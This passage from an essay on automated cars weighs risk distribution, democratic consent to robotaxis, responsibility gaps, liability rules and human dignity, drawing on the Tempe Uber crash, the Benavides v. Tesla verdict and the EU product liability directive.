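Suppose an automated car fails to recognise a man carrying a mattress across the road and kills him, although almost any human driver would have stopped. His family can complain ex post that he would be alive if the legislature had kept automated cars off the road. His chances were better with the cars than without them, but he didn't choose to take those chances. A traveller who decides to fly does choose the risk, but if a friend put him on the plane against his will, the friend couldn't defend himself merely by showing that planes are safer.

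The complaint of the man with the mattress is serious, but it isn't enough to justify keeping the cars out. Nearly every safety measure kills somebody who would otherwise have lived, as ambulances do when they speed through traffic. If the legislature had kept the cars out, 20,000 people in Lin's example who could have lived would have died, and each would have lost as much as he did. Someone who looks only at individual complaints after the event therefore finds equally strong ones on both sides. To choose between them she has to count people, which a theory of rights was supposed to avoid. His complaint seems to be a better reason for saying that somebody owes his family an explanation and compensation.

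The ex ante argument is stronger when a legislature knows little about who will die. If a company discovers that its cars' cameras often miss wheelchair users at dusk, those users face a higher risk than other pedestrians, and they can object before anyone gets hurt. The company can't answer them by citing the average risk to all pedestrians. Better information can therefore defeat an ex ante argument that was sound when the cars went into service.

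### A fleet that endangers people on foot

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin concede that there could be "a major ethical problem" if the cars raise the risk for some group. An invented example shows how that could happen even if the overall risk fell hugely. For simplicity, it treats everyone as either a pedestrian or a car traveller.

| | Deaths with human drivers | Deaths with automated cars | Change |
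|---|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 33,000 | 12,000 | −64% |
| Pedestrians | 7,000 | 8,000 | +14% |
| Total | 40,000 | 20,000 | −50% |

For a welfarist, 20,000 fewer deaths is an excellent result. To find out whether each person is safer, let *c* be how much she travels by car and *w* how much she walks, both as multiples of the average. If her risk rises in proportion to each, the change in her risk is proportional to

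1,000*w* − 21,000*c*

A person is worse off only if *w*, her walking as a multiple of the average, is more than 21 times *c*, her car travel as a multiple of the average. Someone who walks an average amount therefore gains from the change as long as she does at least 5% of the average amount of car travel. The ex ante argument succeeds for nearly everybody, but it fails for people who only walk, because their risk of death rises by a seventh and they get none of the added safety inside the cars.

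A defender of the fleet could reply that these people gain in other ways, such as by using automated taxis for journeys they couldn't make before. That may be enough for someone who wants the journeys, but it doesn't benefit a man who is content to walk to the shops and now faces more danger on the way.

The fleet's engineers might be able to solve the problem, but with more deaths overall. Suppose they could program the cars to give pedestrians more room, so that pedestrian deaths fell to 6,900, but the extra braking and swerving raised deaths in cars to 13,600, for a total of 20,500. An aggregate welfare argument favours the original program because it saves 500 more lives. The ex ante argument favours the program that is safer for pedestrians, because it exposes both groups to less danger than human drivers do.

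Waymo's record is very different from the example in the table. Its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, so people who only walk appear to benefit greatly. The example is closer to what might happen with a less capable fleet, or with one whose makers put their customers first.

Berkey (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, worries about makers of this kind. In one of his cases, a bus carrying 31 people has swerved into the path of an automated car on a cliffside road. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of going over the cliff. If the car steers into the cliff wall, its only occupant has a 10% chance of dying, and the bus is 99% likely to continue safely. The expected death toll is about 28 if the car stays in its lane and less than one if it steers into the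 wall. A car that always protected its occupant might still stay in the lane.

Such situations are very rare, but Berkey thinks a general policy of protecting occupants would move risk onto people in ordinary cars, who would tend to be poorer because automated cars will probably be expensive at first. He cites a 2016 survey in which most American consumers preferred to buy a car that put its occupants first. Berkey concludes that it would be wrong for any company to be the first to sell such a car, but that if one does, its competitors are probably allowed to follow. If he is right, pedestrians and other drivers can't safely rely on companies' restraint, and a regulator would have to check that each group's risk goes down.

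### Shared danger and one-sided danger

Most people put up with traffic partly because they contribute to it. The American legal scholar George Fletcher built a theory of compensation for injuries on this idea in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). He calls risks reciprocal when people subject one another to roughly the same degree of danger. Two pilots flying in the same area do this, so a pilot has to pay for a collision only if he was careless. A pilot also endangers the people in the houses below, who pose no comparable danger to him, so if he crashes into a house, he owes them compensation even if he flew carefully.

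Fletcher bases this on a principle of equal security, by which everyone is entitled to as much safety as is compatible with the same safety for others. He deliberately leaves out the activity's benefits to society. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (Fletcher, 1986), he traces the idea of reciprocity to Kantian principles and contrasts it with a utilitarian test of whether a risk is reasonable.

Reciprocity can explain why drivers have no complaint about each other's ordinary driving, even if they never agreed to the risk. It does not work well for people who only walk, since they endanger drivers very little. Many pedestrians also drive, and over the years they impose about as much danger as they face. A driverless fleet changes this because the company's cars can kill a pedestrian, who can do little more to the company than damage its property.

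Fletcher's own examples suggest that the fleet doesn't break reciprocity merely because nobody at the company can get hurt. When an aeroplane crashes onto a house, he treats its owner like its pilot, although the owner may be nowhere near. For him, reciprocity depends on how much danger the victim creates in return. A pedestrian who often rides in automated taxis creates some, because she sends cars through other people's streets. Someone who neither drives nor rides creates none, so the risk she bears is one-sided, as it already was with human drivers, though much smaller if the machine is five times safer.

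Between cars, reciprocity may eventually count against the human driver. Suppose again that the machine is five times safer than he is. While nearly everyone drives, the danger he creates is part of the ordinary background risk. Once most people ride in automated cars, he exposes them to five times the danger they expose him to. Fletcher says that someone who brings an unruly horse into a city exceeds the shared level of risk from pets, and the last human drivers might be in a similar position.

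Even then, his theory wouldn't support a ban. Fletcher says that a violation of equal security entitles the victim to compensation, not to a court order stopping the activity, because society may need some people to bear more risk than others. On his view, the human driver and the fleet operator could both continue if they paid for the harm they caused.

Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, rejects the principle altogether. He argues that two other considerations override it, namely how far each party could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. These seem closer to what bothers a pedestrian about a robotaxi. She can't easily stay off the street, while the company can slow its cars, and it collects the fares.

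Some people might object to the machine even if the risk were perfectly shared. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, describes replacing a driver with a machine as a wrong in itself, because people owe one another human care and a machine can't give it. On this view, even a safe and efficient machine wrongs people, and anyone it injures should be compensated. A pedestrian may well value being seen by a human driver, but many drivers who hit people never saw them. It is hard to believe she would accept five times the danger in return for care that she often doesn't get.

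### Votes, vetoes and state approval

A vote gives people a say without giving each of them a veto, so democratic consent is useful for questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as how safe the cars must be or whether they may use bus lanes. The losers can accept the result because their votes counted equally. But a majority can't give up rights that belong to someone else. If nearly all voters travelled by car and approved the fleet in the invented example, people who only walk would still not have agreed to a one-seventh increase in the danger they face.

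The result can also depend on whether the city or the state decides. In California, state agencies decide. In August 2023 the state's Public Utilities Commission voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's transport officials and fire chief had objected, largely because stalled cars had obstructed emergency crews, but they had no veto. That October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and dragged her about 20 feet. Regulators then tightened their oversight and Cruise suspended operations, as Fox News' *New York halts robotaxi expansion plan* recounts. The crash supported the city's view that the state had moved too fast, although it did not involve the obstruction of emergency crews, which had been the city's main objection.

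San Diego had a similar dispute three years later. The commission approved Waymo's service there despite a formal protest from the region's transit agency, and the cars began carrying passengers in September 2026. KPBS's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026) reports that the council then passed a resolution asking the state for more local control. One member complained that local officials never had a chance to decide whether the company should be there. Waymo called the resolution premature and said it had trained nearly 300 of the city's emergency workers. But in July the federal safety regulator had noted a pattern of automated vehicles interfering with police and emergency crews.

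The council has a good claim to be heard, because its residents bear the risk and its fire department has to get past the cars. A state can answer that roads cross city boundaries and that a patchwork of local bans would strand passengers, including disabled people who have no other way to travel alone. Both arguments are about which representatives should decide for the pedestrian, and neither shows that she has agreed to the risk.

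Local representatives may disagree among themselves too. In Minneapolis, a majority of the city council and an elected mayor could both claim to speak for the city, but they disagreed about robotaxis. On 1 October 2026 the council voted 7 to 6 to require a licensed person in the driver's seat of every robotaxi. Waymo called this "a de facto ban" and said that none of the 15 other cities where it operates has such a law, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council votes to pass "human monitor" ordinance for driverless rideshares*. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance. He argued in FOX 9's *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (2026) that local governments should help regulate the cars but shouldn't ban them indirectly. Two weeks later the council fell short of the nine votes it needed to override the veto, as FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* reports.

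The council's supporters defended the rule as a safety measure and as protection for nearly 10,000 rideshare drivers. It would probably have protected jobs more than safety, because people are bad at supervising machines that rarely fail. Drivers have every right to ask their representatives to protect their living, but a vote won on that ground is little evidence of whether residents accept the physical risk. The St. Paul council instead ordered a study and wants to hear from residents before it writes any rules, according to FOX 9's *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto*.

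New York state law requires a human driver, so supporters of driverless cars have to win a vote before they can operate a service. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited services outside New York City, but withdrew the plan in February 2026 because the legislature didn't support it. WSKG's *In reversal, Hochul says no way on Waymo outside New York City* (2026) mentions a poll that found the cars deeply unpopular in the state and a petition against them with more than 20,000 signatures. Popa's *New York City has defeated Waymo* (2026) reports that the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions had blocked Waymo's service in the city by June. Massachusetts doesn't allow driverless cars either, though legislators have proposed bills that could change this. Jalopnik's *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* lists Boston among the cities that have rebuffed Waymo.

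When legislators do nothing, existing law stays in force. In New York, their inaction keeps driverless cars out. In Minneapolis, where the state had passed no rules, opponents had to win a vote to restrict them. Inaction therefore helped opponents in New York and the company in Minneapolis, and it did not show what residents wanted in either place.

Money may distort the votes that do take place. Uber and Waymo spent more than $15 million lobbying New York officials in the first half of 2026, according to Jefferson's *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (2026). Most of this seems to have had little to do with automated cars, since an Uber-backed group that campaigned to change insurance rules reported $12.7 million of it. Taxi drivers and their unions are also organised, but some of the people with most at stake have less money behind them. Boston 25 News' *Rideshare union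 speaks out against autonomous vehicles in Cambridge* (2026) reports that at a hearing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where unions protested against automated cars, the city's disability coordinator called the cars "a key to independence" for many people who can't drive.

A ban on human driving would raise the same question about who gets to vote. A state that can overrule San Diego to admit automated cars could also overrule a rural county whose residents still need to drive. If most voters had already switched to automated cars, they would be voting to take away a power they no longer used, and the people who still drove would bear nearly all the loss.

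## Deciding who answers for harm

If a human driver had killed the man carrying the mattress, the victim's family would know whom to ask for an explanation and compensation. A legislature that removes human drivers also removes the people who usually answer for road deaths, so it has to decide who will answer instead.

### Causing, blame, explanation and payment

Calling someone "responsible" for a death can mean four things. She may have caused it, as a falling branch can. She may be to blame, so that others can fairly resent or punish her. She may owe the family an explanation of what happened and why. Or she may have to pay compensation, which doesn't imply that she did anything wrong.

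A careful driver who hits a child running out from between parked cars has caused the injury. Nobody should blame him, but he has to tell the police what happened, and his insurer may have to pay. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) make a similar division among the responsibility gaps that machines can leave, separating gaps in culpability, in accountability to the people affected, in accountability to the public, and in the duty to prevent harm. So even when nobody is to blame for harm a machine causes, there could still be many people who can explain it and pay for it.

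### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn will cause harm for which no person can fairly answer. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a related argument about autonomous weapons. Their shared reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. We can fairly hold a person responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose otherwise.
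2. Some machines learn while they operate, so neither their makers nor their users can predict or prevent everything they do.
3. A machine can't be responsible for what it does.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm these machines cause.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias adds that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors to improve, so the mistake isn't simply a flaw in the product. He thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, so society has to live with the gap in responsibility.

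Sparrow draws a stronger conclusion by adding the premise that people can fight a just war only if someone can justly answer for the deaths in it. He finds that neither the weapon's designers, the commanding officer nor the machine itself can justly answer for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon. He therefore concludes that it is wrong to send such weapons into battle.

One reply to both arguments is that the first premise demands too much control. The owner of a vicious dog can't predict which child it will bite, but she knows it bites and can keep it on a lead. Likewise, a car company can't predict a particular crash, but it knows some crashes will happen. It chooses how much to test the software, where the cars drive and when to release an update. If it chooses carelessly, we can blame it for the crashes that follow.

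This reply doesn't cover a company that took every reasonable precaution. If its car still kills someone, perhaps nobody is to blame, but the same is true of a careful human driver. Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year, 30,000 of them through carelessness, and automated cars would kill 8,000, none through anyone's fault. Deaths with nobody to blame would rise from a quarter of the total to all of it, but the number of such deaths would fall from 10,000 to 8,000. It would be strange to keep human drivers because we could blame them for the other 30,000 deaths.

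A company can also accept responsibility in advance, much as someone who guarantees a friend's loan agrees to pay for a default she can't control. On this view, the first premise is false because a promise can make someone responsible without control. Eidenmüller recounts in *The Rise of Robots and the Law of Humans* that the carmaker Volvo announced in 2015 that it would take responsibility for what its self-driving cars did. Such a promise can settle who pays and who has to explain, but it can't create guilt, just as a mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence doesn't become guilty of his crime.

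Other philosophers accept that there are gaps but deny that they are always bad. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems needn't create a gap and that a gap needn't be a problem. John Danaher goes further and welcomes some gaps, namely those in tragic choices, where every option wrongs somebody, such as deciding which of two patients gets the only ventilator. A person who makes such a choice may carry the guilt for years, and if a machine decides instead, nobody has to.

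Danaher's argument is most persuasive when the choice really is tragic and people have openly agreed on the machine's instructions. It is much less persuasive for bail. A judge might be glad to escape blame when a released defendant commits a crime, but jailing a harmless defendant is often an avoidable mistake, and someone should have a reason to avoid it.

Sparrow's extra premise is hard to apply to traffic. Soldiers kill on purpose, so it is reasonable to insist that someone be able to justify each killing. Nearly all road deaths are accidents, and we keep roads open even though some accidents are nobody's fault. Sparrow doesn't seem to apply the premise to cars either, since ten years later he and Howard argued for letting safer machines drive and prohibiting human driving.

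### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

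| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path crossing the car's |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, switching several times | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
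| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop, but rules written by Uber's engineers delayed its response. Whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object as she walked across the road. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would try to cross away from a crosswalk.

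Uber had added the one-second pause so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake violently. When the pause ended, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. By then hard braking couldn't prevent it, so the software did nothing to soften the impact. The car hit her at 39 mph. If it had braked at the software's maximum of 0.71 *g* as soon as the pause began, it would have hit her at roughly 17 mph with instant brakes, or 27 mph with a 0.3-second delay.

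Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The simulated car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of her movements and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

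Vasquez was the remaining safeguard. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up with one second left. Investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), however, Vasquez's lawyers said she was reading work messages on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

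The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and failure to guard against their growing inattention as contributing causes. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's inadequate supervision of testing. The board gave the public a detailed explanation of the crash, but it does not assign blame or decide who should pay, and federal law keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits for damages.

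Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash.

The Tempe crash is a poor example of a responsibility gap, though it is often the first one people give. The rules that led to Herzberg's death were not machine-learned. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally seen people cross away from crosswalks, and its training prepared operators for such crossings. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told investigators its revised software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact. The difficulty was how to divide the blame among the several people who had enough control to prevent her death, and the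 criminal courts gave all of it to one of them.

### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

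Vasquez fits part of this description. The job Uber gave her posed the handover problem in its worst form, because she had to watch a car that rarely required intervention and then take control within seconds when it did. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointed at the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

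But she had far more control than Elish's term suggests. She could have put the phone away, and she could have taken control of the car by touching the brake. Prosecutors had good reason to say that she had "one job and one job only". The better complaint is that the company faced no criminal charge, though it had designed an almost impossible job and then barely checked whether anyone was doing it.

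Someone with a nominal power to override a machine can be in a worse position than Vasquez. If a hospital gives a doctor thirty seconds to approve each diagnosis from its software, her signature makes her the obvious person to blame for an error she had no time to find. Matthias noticed this problem in software that diagnoses lung cancer where no specialist is available. He points out that if an expert could check every result, nobody would need the software.

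This is a reason to prefer full removal to a human supervisor who can't supervise effectively. If nobody is in the driver's seat, prosecutors can't end their inquiries with the driver. Britain has moved partly in this direction by giving users of self-driving cars immunity for how the car drives. But blame can still fall on the next closest person, such as the remote worker who wrongly told a Waymo in Austin that a school bus's signals were off, or the pedestrian herself.

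### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A civil case from Florida divided responsibility very differently. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires the driver to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured (Insurance Journal, 2026).

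In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports damages of $19.5 million for Benavides' estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate for a loss. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it.

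Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal court that hears appeals from Florida. The victims' side says that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

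McGee and Vasquez made almost the same mistake, since both were looking down because of a phone while a machine did much of the driving. In a criminal case, the prosecutor chooses whom to charge, and the court decides whether that person is guilty. A civil jury can divide responsibility by percentages, so the jury could find McGee mostly at fault and still hold Tesla liable. It could also hold Tesla liable for making drivers too confident. Uber did something similar to Vasquez by leaving her alone with a machine that rarely failed.

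Much of the appeal is about blame rather than payment. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or, failing that, cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation. If the court counts only the compensation Tesla owes, the cap would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber (2026) objects that the verdict would require carmakers to add features that aren't industry standard.

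Plaintiffs' lawyers reply that liability encourages companies to make safer products, according to Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026). This is plausible when a company can cheaply prevent the harm, for example by checking whether the driver is watching the road. It is less plausible if juries award huge sums after crashes that no reasonable design would have prevented, because a company might then withdraw a feature that saves lives overall.

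### Five candidates for paying

When a fully automated car crashes, there is no driver to bear two-thirds of the responsibility, as McGee did. In 2017, Eidenmüller asked who should pay if we could design the law from scratch, and compared five possibilities: nobody, the car's manufacturer, the company that made its AI, the owner, and the car itself.

If nobody pays, victims bear the loss. Manufacturers then ignore the cost of accidents, so they sell too many cars too cheaply and have too little reason to make them safe. Eidenmüller adds that under such a rule people might refuse to buy or use the cars.

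He prefers to make the manufacturer strictly liable, so that a victim has to prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The manufacturer knows the technology best and can reduce the risk most cheaply. If it were liable only for carelessness, courts would have to decide how much care is enough in designing a complex new machine, which they are poorly placed to do. The manufacturer would also have no reason to count the cost of accidents that happen despite reasonable care, so it could sell too many cars.

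If the AI supplier had to pay victims directly, courts would need to separate its mistakes from those of the firm that installed the software. Eidenmüller would instead let victims claim from the car manufacturer, which could then recover the money under its contract with the supplier. He would also require manufacturers to carry insurance, since a right to compensation is worthless if the manufacturer can't pay.

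One idea is to make the car itself pay. The police in St. Gallen, Switzerland, once took something like this idea seriously. In 2015 they seized a robot from an art installation after it had bought ecstasy and a fake Hungarian passport online, and they released it three months later. But a car has no money, so it could pay only if somebody else bought its insurance, and we would still have to decide who that should be. Eidenmüller also rejects the idea because it would require treating the car as a legal person.

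His preferred rule is less strict than it sounds, because the victim still has to prove a defect. Suppose the car that killed the man with the mattress is five times safer than human drivers overall. The man's family gets nothing if a car is defective only when it is more dangerous than a human driver, but they win easily if it is defective whenever it makes a fatal mistake that almost any human would have avoided. A rule that made the manufacturer pay for every death its car caused, defect or not, would avoid this dispute.

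But such a rule could discourage safer cars if human drivers paid only for carelessness. Suppose a human driver causes $1,000 of harm a year, half of it carelessly, and so pays $500. A machine that is 40% safer causes $600 of harm, but its manufacturer pays all of it, so the machine costs more to insure. If the machine were five times safer than the human driver, the manufacturer would pay only $200. A legislature could also remove the disincentive by making human drivers strictly liable.

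Strict manufacturer liability has another weakness, which Eidenmüller recognises. A car that drives more is likely to crash more, and the owner decides how much it drives. American crashes in 2019 caused about 42 cents of harm per mile driven. At a fifth of that rate, an automated car would cause about 8 cents of harm per mile. A taxi company that drives each car 60,000 miles a year would cause about $4,800 of harm per car each year, and a private owner who drives 10,000 miles would cause $800. If the manufacturer sells equal numbers to each and builds the average, $2,800 a year, into every price, the private owner pays $2,000 a year too much. Neither pays more for driving an extra mile, so an owner who sends an empty car around the block pays nothing for the added accident risk.

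Eidenmüller suggests making owners share the liability according to how much they drive, or selling every car with insurance whose price depends on the manufacturer, the model and the owner's use. Insurers already offer policies that record a car's speed, distance and time of travel with a device on board. For an automated car they would need little more than the mileage and the type of road, which would intrude less on privacy. A robotaxi company that pays for its own crashes already has the right incentive, because it also decides how far its cars drive.

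### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's new product liability directive follows Eidenmüller's approach in part. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, whether sold inside a car or separately. If a defect causes death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) or damage to private property, the manufacturer must compensate the victims even if it was careful. A company that supplied a defective component, such as the driving software, can be liable alongside the carmaker, so the victim may claim the full amount from either.

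A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account the product's ability to learn after it goes on sale. A manufacturer that still controls a car through software updates can't escape liability by showing that the car was safe when it left the factory. It can also be liable for failing to provide a safety update. This weakens the excuse in Matthias's lift example, since a manufacturer can't avoid paying just because the machine changed itself.

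The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. A family with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the company to disclose what it knows, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the car was defective. If the case is still too technically complex to prove, the family need only show that a defect, or its link to the death, is likely. The company then has to prove otherwise.

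One of the directive's defences preserves a version of the responsibility gap. A manufacturer can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. Member states may remove this defence under certain conditions. Where they keep it, the victim of such a defect may get no compensation under the directive.

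European victims can also claim outside the directive. In Germany, for example, a car's keeper, usually its owner, is strictly liable for injuries the car causes and must have insurance. The family could claim from that insurer without proving a defect and leave the insurer to pursue the manufacturer. If the premium depends on mileage, the keeper also has a reason to drive less.

The directive does much less for people harmed by automated decisions about credit or bail. It allows claims by patients injured by faulty diagnostic software, but not claims for discrimination or purely financial loss, such as the cost of a wrongly refused loan. An applicant rejected by faulty lending software therefore has to rely on some other law.

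### What payment leaves out

A state could guarantee payment without requiring proof of a defect or fault. New Zealand has done roughly this for accidental injuries since 1974. A public scheme pays for treatment and part of the victim's lost earnings, and in exchange she gives up the right to sue for compensation. A similar scheme for automated cars would pay the family of the man with the mattress quickly and spare them a dispute about what counts as a defect. A welfarist would still want the manufacturer's contributions to the scheme to depend on its cars' safety record, since otherwise it would have less reason to improve them.

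Many bereaved families also want to know what happened and whether it will happen again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people still expect an account when something goes wrong, even though a complex machine makes this harder to find out. But automated cars record far more than human drivers remember. Vasquez told investigators she had been using the car's control tablet just before the crash, but its data showed that she hadn't. The obstacle is usually that the company owns the records. Uber settled within days, but the full explanation took twenty months and a federal investigation. A guarantee of payment should therefore come with a duty to give the data to an independent investigator, who publishes the findings.

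People can legitimately demand blame only when somebody did something wrong. If a company hid a known defect, a payment from an insurance fund would treat a wrong as bad luck. Punitive damages or a prosecution can correct this, so a payment scheme shouldn't rule them out. If the company did everything it reasonably could, the family's wish for someone to punish is understandable, but nobody has a duty to satisfy it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses the objection that when a machine causes harm, there may be nobody who can fairly be punished. This objection is serious when a company at fault escapes punishment, but less so when nobody was at fault.

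Apology is different, because people can owe something like an apology without being to blame. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect him to feel worse than a bystander would, and we would think badly of him if he simply noted that he had been driving carefully. He might visit the parents, and the visit might matter to them.

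When a driverless car kills someone, no person stands in this relation to the death. An executive can visit the family, express the company's regret and admit any mistake it made. But she wasn't there, and her lawyers may have approved what she says. Some families would lose something as a result, although many drivers never apologise either, and some flee the scene. That loss seems far too small to justify more deaths, since no family would choose to lose someone in order to receive a sincere apology.

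Compensation is a less adequate remedy when the harm comes from a decision about someone. If software wrongly keeps a man in jail, compensation can help with his lost wages, but he also has a claim to know why he is being held, and he needs to know while someone can still release him.

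## Testing the change against human dignity

If a court wrongly jails a man because of a software prediction, he may object that no machine should have decided his case, whatever explanation or compensation he gets. His objection appeals to human dignity, the equal worth of every person, which nobody may sacrifice for others' benefit.

Automated cars raise other objections about dignity. A pedestrian might say that programmers have no business deciding in advance whom a car should hit in a crash. A driver might say that a law forcing her to use the car makes her a mere component of a traffic system. We have to test these objections separately, because someone could accept everything an automated car does and still refuse to let a machine decide whether he goes to jail.

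### The hijacked aeroplane

The best-known ruling on sacrificing some people to save others concerns a German law on shooting down aircraft. In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small aircraft, circled above Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he could make a phone call to the United States. He got his call and landed without a fight. Two years later, the new law let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone was about to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop it.

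Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, declared this power void, partly because the constitution didn't allow the federal government to use military weapons in response to a disaster. The court also held that shooting down innocent passengers would violate their right to life and their dignity, because the state may not treat a person as a mere object. The passengers and crew could neither escape nor influence what happened to them, and the state would be killing them as a means of saving others.

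The judges rejected several arguments against this conclusion. They called the idea that passengers agree to the risk by boarding "an entirely preposterous fiction". Nor did they accept that the passengers were about to die anyway as a justification, because the constitution protects a life equally however little of it is left. The minister would also rarely know that they were doomed. Pilots told the court that a fighter crew can see very little of what is happening inside another aircraft, so the order would usually rest on suspicion. The judges also rejected the argument that the passengers had become part of the weapon, because it treated people as part of a thing.

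The most serious argument was that the state also has a duty to protect the people on the ground. The court accepted this duty but said that the state may fulfil it only by constitutional means. It found that shooting down an aircraft with only the attackers aboard would not violate their dignity, because they could turn back at any time and making them bear the consequences of their plan treats them as responsible people.

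The court's reasoning doesn't depend on how many people are on the ground, so a larger number would not have changed the result. A welfarist will find that result hard to accept when the passengers have five minutes to live and thousands of people could be saved.

### Programming a car for a crash

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had to decide what this judgment meant for cars. Germany's transport minister appointed its 14 members, who included executives from two carmakers, a bishop and a former Constitutional Court judge as chairman. Under their rules, a car that can't avoid a crash must damage property or hit animals rather than injure people, and must never choose between people by age, sex or health. Programmers may try to reduce the number of injuries in general, but they may not "offset" victims against one another. The rules also forbid people who create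 traffic risks from sacrificing those who play no part in creating them.

It isn't obvious how programmers can minimise injuries without offsetting victims against one another. The commission answers with the ex ante argument that Nida-Rümelin, who spoke to its members about such dilemmas, had already made for automated cars. A program that lowers every road user's risk equally is in everyone's interest as long as nobody knows whom it will kill. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone even though a few people have a fatal reaction.

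But the commission refuses to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several. It accepts that saving as many people as possible may be reasonable when all of them are already in danger, but admits that its members could not fully agree on this. Von Ungern-Sternberg calls these findings "rather cryptic".

Not knowing who will die can't distinguish the car from the aeroplane, because the aviation law was also a general rule. When parliament passed it, nobody knew who would be aboard a hijacked aircraft. Many people who fly also work in tall buildings, so the law might have made them safer overall. The people who challenged it were simply frequent flyers. If not knowing who will die were enough to justify a rule, the court should have upheld the law.

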